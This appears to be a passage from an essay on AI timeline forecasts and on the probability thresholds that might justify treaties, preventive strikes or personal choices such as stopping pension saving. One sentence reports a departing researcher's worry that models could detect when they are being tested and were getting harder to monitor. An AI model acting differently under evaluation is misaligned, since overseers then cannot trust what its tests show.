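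A clear line has the opposite weakness, because a state then knows what to hide. A government that knows its rivals will act at 10^24 operations can keep its visible training runs just below that level and do the rest in secret. Scher and colleagues propose many ways to catch cheating, including tracking chips from the factory, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. They would also restrict research, because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, and a fixed limit would become less safe if that continued.

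The council that approves inspections, however, begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The council would also need consensus to rule that a member had broken the treaty, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. Each would gather its own intelligence, but if one suspected the other and could not get an inspection, its only remaining remedy under the treaty would be unilateral action. That exposes the arrangement to the unilateralist's curse, since any member can decide that its evidence is credible and attack, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

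Hendrycks and colleagues would make MAIM more stable by having states agree on a ladder of escalation and on inspections. A covert cyberattack that spoils a training run is less dangerous than a missile, and a state that made a mistake could stop at that step. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, argues that states will feel the urge to sabotage anyway and that deterrence can redirect that urge with stabilising measures. If that premise is right, the objection that MAIM is dangerous applies to the current situation as well as to the proposal.

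The premise is open to doubt. IAPS divides it into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence; China will then resort to sabotage; and the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Someone who gave each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all three at 34 percent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford identifies another assumption, that superintelligence leads to world domination. A government that doesn't believe this has much less reason to attack.

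In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios in which a state might go to war over AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent somebody else from getting one. On this analysis, the leading country is more likely to attack than the lagging country, on which MAIM concentrates.

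Anthropic's Jack Clark concluded from the RAND work, in his newsletter Import AI, that policymakers must understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but that a preventive attack becomes more likely the more firmly they believe in its importance. A public forecast that AGI is near could therefore increase the risk of war even if no treaty or doctrine mentioned forecasts.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two other RAND researchers, propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make itself more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of progress. This strategy doesn't depend on recognising when a threshold has been crossed, and a false alarm would cost only the money spent on defences. But better defences against a rival country may not help against a superintelligence that nobody controls,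 which is MIRI's main fear.

### Strikes on countries expected to build weapons

Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents for using force, but they caution that a precedent shows "that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective."

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel's government announced that Iraq had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs. It described its sources as reliable "beyond any doubt" but gave no probability. It said it attacked then because the reactor would start operating within months, and bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

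In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 to study what followed. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make nuclear weapons but had no dedicated weapons programme in 1981. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Without the reactor, Iraq's scientists had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult. But they were on the verge of succeeding when the Gulf War interrupted them ten years later.

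The strike therefore gained time but increased the long-term danger. Under the cost-loss rule, the share of the loss it averted may have been positive for a few years and negative after that. No probability is high enough to justify an action that makes the feared event more likely. Defenders of the strike reply that with a working reactor, Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the commander of Israel's air force for making the American task easier.

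The 2003 invasion of Iraq followed a much more detailed forecast. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly assessed Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate. They had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and only "moderate confidence" that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to get one between 2007 and 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, finding no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear programme. The public version left out much of this uncertainty.

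The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to find weapons of mass destruction, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended his nuclear programme and destroyed his chemical stockpile in 1991. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. More than 4,000 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed.

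Two details of the Iraq case bear on triggers for AI. First, the analysts stated with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the weapons programmes, so they treated gaps in the evidence as signs of concealment. This is tempting whenever the other side has a reason to hide. Second, better evidence was on its way. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 their nuclear chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and it seems that by then no new evidence could have changed the decision.

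In June 2025, governments disagreed about whether Iran would soon have a nuclear weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one and that its leader had not authorised it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have one within a year, perhaps within months. Both could cite Iran's stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, because how soon it became a bomb depended on a political decision. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites nine days later. Roughly a thousand people died in Iran and about thirty in Israel.

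President Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. An early, low-confidence assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. International inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and for months could not say what had happened to the enriched uranium. The attack also made Netanyahu's forecast impossible to check.

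Other cases turned out better. In 2007, American analysts had high confidence that Syria was secretly building a reactor but low confidence that it had a nuclear weapons programme. President George W. Bush decided not to bomb the building, but Israel did. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor, and Syria is not known to have built another. Restraint has succeeded too. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it. China tested a bomb in October 1964, as they had expected, but the war that some of them feared did not follow.

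A handful of well-known cases is too few to estimate how often preventive strikes succeed. The record is also an imperfect guide to AI. Nuclear weapons require materials that inspectors can weigh and facilities that take years to build, so a country's progress toward them is probably easier to judge than its progress toward superintelligence.

### Words in place of numbers

Analysts in 2002 judged it "likely" that Iraq would have a nuclear weapon by 2009, which could mean a probability of 55 percent or 85 percent. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, had already shown how widely the meaning of such words could vary.

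Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes how his office judged in 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility", though no attack came. When a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

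If a response is worth taking only when the probability is above 50 percent, a reader who takes a phrase to mean 20 percent should do nothing, while one who takes the same phrase to mean 80 percent should act. Kent proposed fixing the meaning of each phrase. "Probable" would mean about 75 percent, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93 percent, give or take 6. Many of his colleagues resisted, and he never got the whole intelligence community to adopt the scale. US intelligence agencies now have a similar one, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent.

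The "confidence" levels in the Iraq estimate describe how good the analysts thought their evidence was, not how probable they thought the event was. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. A policymaker can easily misread "high confidence" as "very probable."

The three AI proposals describe their triggers in qualitative terms such as "too close", "unacceptable" and "credible evidence". A treaty might need such terms, since governments that would never agree on a threshold of 30 percent may agree on "credible". But the disagreement would then return when one government had decided to act and another had to decide whether to treat the action as an attack. Members of MIRI's proposed treaty would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a country whose data centre had been struck would be unlikely to find the evidence credible.

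### The one percent doctrine

A rule with a numerical threshold is not necessarily sensible. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind described a November 2001 meeting at which Cheney, by then vice president, heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response."

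The cost-loss rule supports part of this. A bomb in a large city might kill 500,000 people, so a 1 percent chance of one means 5,000 expected deaths. Questioning the scientists, as Pakistan did, does almost no harm in comparison and would be justified at a much lower probability. The mistake is to treat the 1 percent chance "as a certainty". If the bomb were certain, a response that prevented it could be worth up to 500,000 lives. At 1 percent the limit is 5,000, or 2,500 if the response has only an even chance of working. The doctrine therefore sets the limit a hundred times too high.

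Treating a 1 percent chance of disaster as a certainty can also require officials both to act and not to act. A harsh response may itself have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, for example by bringing down the government of a country with nuclear weapons. And governments face many unlikely threats. Of a hundred threats with a 1 percent chance each, 99 on average will come to nothing, so a government that responded to all of them as certainties would fight many unnecessary wars.

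Applying the rule to Iraq shows why it matters which event a forecast describes. Suppose "likely" meant a 70 percent chance that Iraq would get a nuclear weapon, and there was a 2 percent chance that it would then use one against a city or give one to terrorists who would. The chance of a nuclear attack would be 1.4 percent. If the attack would kill 500,000 people, the rule would justify a response that killed up to 7,000, far fewer than the war killed. The 2 percent is invented, but the analysts had low confidence about when Saddam would use such weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

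Extinction changes the result because the possible loss is so large. If a forbidden training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing superintelligence, which then has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 800,000 lives. By this arithmetic, a state could justify a strike that killed thousands. But if the target belongs to a nuclear power and the strike has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills 100 million, the expected deaths from war are 1 million, and the strike is no longer justified. Halving the chance of war would justify it again. I don't think anyone can estimate either probability to within a factor of two, so for a loss as large as extinction, the rule is sound but gives a government very little guidance about a particular strike.

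### Forecasts that regulators ask for

The European Union asks AI companies for a forecast and attaches a much milder consequence to it. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must divide the most serious risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards they will need at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached.

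The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies may draw on surveys and on joint forecasts with other developers, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainty. No date or probability in the forecast obliges anyone to stop. If a company expects to reach the next tier in nine months, both the company and the EU's AI Office, which receives its safety framework, know that its safeguards have to be ready by then.

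A false alarm under this arrangement leads a company to prepare too early, which is usually tolerable. The forecasts are also easier to score than forecasts of transformative AI, because they concern the company's own models and a fairly specific ability. After a company had reached several tiers, the AI Office could see whether it tended to expect them too late. That record would be useful if the company's forecasts might one day trigger more drastic action.

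The company still makes the forecast, defines the tiers and largely decides when it has reached one. It could give itself more time by predicting a late date or setting the next tier slightly higher. The public may not be able to tell, since companies need only publish a summary of their frameworks, and only where that helps assess or reduce the risks. Signing the code is also optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

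## Personal decisions based on AI timelines

Some people have stopped saving for retirement, left university or resigned from an AI company because of their expectations about AI. They usually cite a general belief that AI is close or dangerous, and hardly anyone states in advance what probability would make them act.

### What people say they have done

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reports that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, does not pay into a 401(k) retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around when he could use it. Dan Hendrycks told Wong that he expects everything to be automated by then, if people are still here. Elon Musk also advises against saving for retirement, but because he thinks AI will create abundance and saving "won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). None of the three gives a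 probability at which saving stops being worthwhile.

Most people who write about this on forums describe smaller changes. In the LessWrong thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, one person had cut 401(k) contributions because the money would be out of reach for almost four decades. Another was leaving particle physics for AI safety research, and a third was reconsidering having children. A doctor in India thought they would more likely than not be dead by their forties, but still intended to marry and have children, and kept saving because money would matter most if AI arrived slowly.

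One contributor to the thread came close to proposing a trigger, writing that someone who thinks AI could be anywhere from 10 to 200 years away should live normally but change their savings plan if they see strong signs that it is five to ten years off. When another user asked what such a sign would look like, the contributor had no great indicators to offer.

Some students have also based decisions about university on AI timelines. *College life with short AGI timelines* is an essay by a recent Harvard graduate whose median estimate for AGI fell from 20 years to 3 during the degree and has since risen to 5. The graduate designed a major with few demanding courses, which freed hundreds of hours for AI safety research, but now regrets skipping some advanced statistics. By the graduate's count, about ten students in Boston have left university or taken leave because of AGI in the past three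 years. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, an undergraduate cited probabilities as a reason to consider leaving, including a 48 percent chance of AGI before 2028 on the prediction market Manifold, but didn't say what probability would be high enough to justify it.

The best-known resignation is Jacob Coxon's. He left Anthropic in September 2026, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had worked at the two companies for three years, including four months at Anthropic, and left two months before his first shares would have vested. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This statement gives a date but no probability, since "could" is consistent with a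 chance of either 1 percent or 90 percent.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what competition would lead it to do later. He also worried that models had become harder to monitor and could detect when they were being tested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic leading alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether they can reduce it more from inside a company or outside.

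Protesters have acted on similar beliefs. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop trying to build AGI. He described the situation as an emergency and did not tie his protest to a probability threshold.

### Surveys and interest rates

These people chose to write a post or talk to a reporter, so their accounts don't show how common such decisions are. Surveys of behaviour are scarce. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that a Business Insider newsletter asked readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving, and about 6 percent of roughly 200 respondents said they would let AI take care of the future. The respondents were self-selected, and they were asked about their attitude, not what they had done with their money.

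Financial markets offer an indirect measurement that covers far more people. In January 2023 Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would therefore demand more and borrowers would offer more. In the standard textbook formula, the real rate is roughly

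impatience + annual chance of extinction + gamma × growth in consumption

Gamma is the parameter in Jones's model for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If impatience is 1 percent, gamma is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the interest rate is 3 percent. The rate rises to 11 percent if people expect consumption to grow by 10 percent a year. A 50 percent chance of extinction by 2035 would roughly halve the value of a bond that matures then, adding about 8 percentage points to its annual yield.

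Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, and they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were radically underestimating it. Real rates are more useful for ruling out strong beliefs among investors than weak ones. If investors saw a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2035, the yield would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates.

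Real rates have since risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, estimate that the long-run US rate has increased by about 1 percentage point since 2020. To test whether AI news contributed, they added up the rate changes in three-day windows around AI model releases. If AI news were pushing rates up, the total should have been positive, but rates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained.

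*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found the same pattern around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some long-term government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users moved their AGI forecasts earlier. Investors therefore seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest. Under a simple version of the same theory, the falls imply that the average release made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or an end to scarcity.

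Yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth. One possible reason is that AI profits go mainly to wealthy people, who save a large share of them and buy safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests another reason, that growth from AI would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return on it.

Some analysts see AI pushing interest rates up. A Reuters columnist wrote in 2026 that long-term bond markets might finally be adjusting to the latest AI spending plans. But the main mechanism is that companies borrow to build data centres, which they would also do if they expected AI to be profitable but not transformative. Other shocks make it harder to attribute higher rates to AI, since *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) finds large jumps in real yields after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start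 of the US-Iran war.

The theory is open to dispute. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that slow ageing, money may be worth more to them in the future, so they would save. The low rates of 2023 are still fairly good evidence that most investors did not expect imminent extinction or explosive growth, but poor evidence about whether they saw a 5 or 10 percent chance of either. A few thousand people who had stopped saving would not have changed the rates.

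### A pension and a 50 percent trigger

Suppose a 30-year-old in 2026 plans to pay $10,000 a year into a pension until she is 65. She has promised herself that she will stop if her probability of transformative AI by 2035 passes 50 percent, and it just has. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035, she will start paying again. The table assumes that her savings grow by 5 percent a year after inflation.

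| | Keeps paying | Pays half until 2035 | Pays nothing until 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money to spend by 2035 | $0 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Savings in 2035 | $110,000 | $55,000 | $0 |
| Savings at 65 if AI does not come | $903,000 | $707,000 | $511,000 |
| Annual payment after 2035 needed to reach $903,000 | $10,000 | $13,800 | $17,700 |

If AI comes by 2035 and makes money useless, through extinction or abundance, she was right to stop and has had $90,000 more to spend. If it doesn't come, she loses 43 percent of her pension despite missing only about a quarter of the payments, because the earliest payments have the most time to grow. Stopping is still reversible, because she can make up the loss by paying 77 percent more every year from the age of 39, but she can't recover any contributions her employer would have made.

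Stopping saving works out worst if AI comes and savings matter more afterwards. Someone who stopped might lose her job to AI at 39 and have to live on what she owns. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to save before transformative AI arrives, because their wealth at that point determines their share of the AI labour that replaces human work. The Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* suggests that older workers could face a slower version of the same problem. A pension may also be a better place for savings than an ordinary account. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* points out that means tests generally ignore retirement accounts, which could be useful if governments paid an income only to people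 without other money.

Halving the payments halves both the gain and the loss. It is a sensible compromise because the first dollars of savings matter most. *Rational retirement plans* argues for saving less but not stopping, mainly because someone who reaches old age with nothing is much worse off than someone with a small pension. For someone who would normally save 10 percent of her income and whose relative risk aversion (gamma) is 1, a 50 percent chance that savings will be useless lowers the best rate to about 5.3 percent, and an 80 percent chance lowers it to 2.2 percent. The best rate reaches zero only if she is certain that savings will be useless.

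*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) proposes multiplying normal retirement saving by the probability that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement. For a saver who plans to stop contributing once she gives AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035, this rule would replace the 2035 cutoff with her retirement date. If she reaches that 50 percent forecast and also gives AI a 75 percent chance by 2061, when she turns 65, she would save a quarter of the usual amount. She would also have cut back gradually as her forecast rose, instead of contributing in full at 49 percent and nothing at 51.

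But Denkenberger's rule treats savings as useless once AI arrives. Suppose instead that AI's arrival is equally likely to make savings useless to a saver or to make them matter twice as much. With a 50 percent chance of arrival, the average weight on savings is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, the same as in a world without AI, so she has no reason to cut her payments. Her decision depends more on what she expects after AI arrives than on whether the forecast has passed 50 percent.

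### Do people who carry on as normal believe their forecasts?

*Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025) asked forum users who think they might die soon because of AI whether they live as if they believe it. The question implies that people who don't act on a forecast don't really believe it. One user, VictorW, replied that "99% business as usual" for several years would be good enough for most people, because replacing most workers would take many years even after AI could do every remote job. Another, a university teacher who loved both family and work, said they would change nothing however little time was left.

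The teacher's reply shows that a person can believe a forecast and have no better plan. But the charge has some force, because someone who gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2035 should be able to explain making exactly the same plans as someone who gives it 1 percent. The pension example gives one possible explanation, but many people have probably never done the calculation.

Drastic action doesn't prove strong belief. A young programmer might quit her job over a 20 percent chance of AGI because she could easily find another, while an older colleague with a family might stay despite putting the chance at 60 percent.

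Advocates of caution argue for planning around the whole range of possible dates, because a median forecast of 2035 leaves an even chance that transformative AI arrives later, perhaps decades later. Suppose a student who leaves university to work on AI safety would achieve 10 units of good whenever transformative AI arrives. If she finishes her degree first, she would achieve nothing if it arrives within three years and 30 units if it arrives later. Leaving does more expected good only if the chance of transformative AI within three years is above two thirds.

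This is why forum users tend to recommend steps that keep options open. In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old mathematics student who had read a forecast of AGI in about 2027 asked whether to leave university. Someone who had left a master's course because of AI suggested taking a break or switching subjects instead. A commenter on *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* wrote that degrees may become more valuable to employers as AI makes it harder to judge applicants by test assignments. The Harvard graduate asks friends who want to leave, "Drop out to do what?", but encourages those who already have a full-time job in AI safety to go.

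If the short forecast is right, a student who follows a cautious plan will have spent her last useful years on coursework. How much that matters depends on what she wants. The person who left the master's course did not regret it, but they already had a bachelor's degree and had not left to improve their own life.

### Harm to oneself or others

No forecast of AI justifies harming oneself or anyone else. Death and serious injury can't be undone if the forecast later changes, as the Harvard graduate's did within a few years. Well-informed people also disagree widely about the probabilities, so anyone who acted this way would be risking a life on a disputed estimate.

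The supposed benefit is speculative as well. Several companies in more than one country are developing AI. Harming one person would not stop them, and it could easily discredit people who warn about the risks and make cooperation harder. Under the cost-loss rule, an action that averts none of the loss is not worth taking even if the loss is certain. A higher probability of catastrophe therefore would not justify the harm, and a person's fear does not give them a right to hurt others.

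Despair about AI is a reason to seek help, and anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm should contact a doctor or a crisis line straight away. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person said their expected date for AI had moved about 20 years closer within a few months, and compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. They went to counselling and found that antidepressants helped. They now work on AI, spend more freely, see more of the people they love, and still save for retirement.

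## The record of forecasts of transformative AI

Anyone who promises to act when the probability of transformative AI reaches 50 percent needs a forecast good enough to show whether it has. Most forecasters agree that the probability by 2040 is above 10 percent, but they disagree about whether it is above 50. Some of the best-known forecasters have moved their estimates for the same date across 50 percent more than once.

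### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Both dates assume AGI arrives before 2100, which each group considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' probability of AGI is about 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, and it passes 50 percent in about 2057. A government with a 50 percent threshold would therefore act when the experts' probability was only 40 percent if it took "median 2050" to mean an even chance by 2050.

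The panel would also judge whether AGI had arrived, based on whether more than half of its members agreed that it existed.

The leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for recognising it. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), traces his forecasts during the year. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October two to three. The far end of his range moved from spring 2031 to autumn 2029 in six months. But "two to three years" could mean a 60 percent chance or a 90 percent chance.

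Amodei wrote in February 2025 that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. On Sherman Kent's scale, "almost certain" means about 93 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the industry had entered the "AGI era", according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (Abdullahi, 2026). Abdullahi also noted that OpenAI had launched its new model without a result on one of its own tests of economically useful work.

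Some independent forecasters now expect equally fast progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Members of the same group returned to roughly that date in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A company with this level of AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

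In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

In 2020, Metaculus users expected AGI in about 50 years, and in 2025 they expected it in about five. By early 2026, their median forecast was about 2033. Metaculus's stricter AGI question requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, solve programming problems, answer multiple-choice questions and assemble a model car from instructions. A company's AI could automate most office work without meeting these criteria if it couldn't assemble the car.

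The table compares these forecasts for one date, the end of 2030.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast | Above 50% by end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI | About 20% by 2039 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI | About 40% by 2047 | No |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI | Median about 2033 | No |
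| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but surprised if nothing close by end of 2028 | Yes |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years | Yes, if he means "probably" |
| Amodei | February 2025 | "Country of geniuses" | "Almost certainly" by 2030 | Yes |

Greenblatt earlier forecast a 50 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by March 2031, which would miss this threshold by three months.

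Part of the gap exists because the panel answered six months before the November forecasts. Part of it exists because the forecasts are about different events, and AI could take over AI research before it could do every other office job. But the disagreement predates 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts. Someone who bases a trigger on a single expert's forecast therefore ignores about half of the uncertainty.

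It is easier to tell whether the probability has passed 10 percent, at least for a later date. The experts on the panel put the probability by 2040 near 20 percent, and everyone else in the table puts it higher. Only Amodei's wording clearly meets a threshold of 90 percent by the end of 2030.

### How wording changes the answer

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with similar questions each time. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year in which the combined forecast reached 50 percent was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. It moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

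A promise to act once a survey showed a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2050 would have fallen due in 2023. The same promise about occupations would not have come close, because the 50 percent date for full automation of every occupation was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later.

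AI Impacts also varied the form of the question, asking some researchers for the years in which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and others for the probability by particular years. Those asked for probabilities tended to imply later dates. AI Impacts combined the answers by fitting a curve to each person's replies and averaging the curves, but this does not show which form of the question produces better forecasts. The form can affect whether a trigger is met. A company that has promised to act at 50 percent would naturally ask, "What is the chance by 2035?" It would tend to get a lower probability than the one implied by answers to "When will the chance reach 50 percent?"

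Even careful researchers can misinterpret survey answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* objects that respondents could not choose "none of these", even if they expected less progress than the slow scenario. That scenario was fairly ambitious, since it included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* compares this with Metaculus, where the median forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032.

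*Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, and the accompanying report originally misstated what the panel's percentages meant. The institute had asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the closest to reality, but reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ widely. Suppose every panelist is sure that 25 percent of the panel will pick "rapid" and 75 percent will pick "moderate". The average answer for "rapid" is 25 percent, but every panelist is certain that the panel's majority choice will be "moderate". An action tied to a 20 percent probability of "rapid" would be triggered even though the 25 percent was not a probability. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the problem, and the institute corrected both documents.

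### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of transformative AI itself cannot be scored yet, but some forecasts of AI progress have reached their dates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity and about nearer events, including whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the AI experts 8.6 percent, according to Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

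The institute scored three other AI forecasts at the same time, on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY).

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A 10 percent trigger would have gone off for three of the four results with the experts' forecasts, but for only one with the superforecasters'. A 50 percent trigger would have missed all four with either group's forecasts. These forecasts were from 2022, and people who kept revising them would probably have done better. Faster progress in language models also raises all four scores together, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

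Newer forecasts have mostly been too low as well. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best model to score 14 percent in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI outpaced most of the panel's near-term expectations.

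In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours. More than four fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by December had happened within 18 days.

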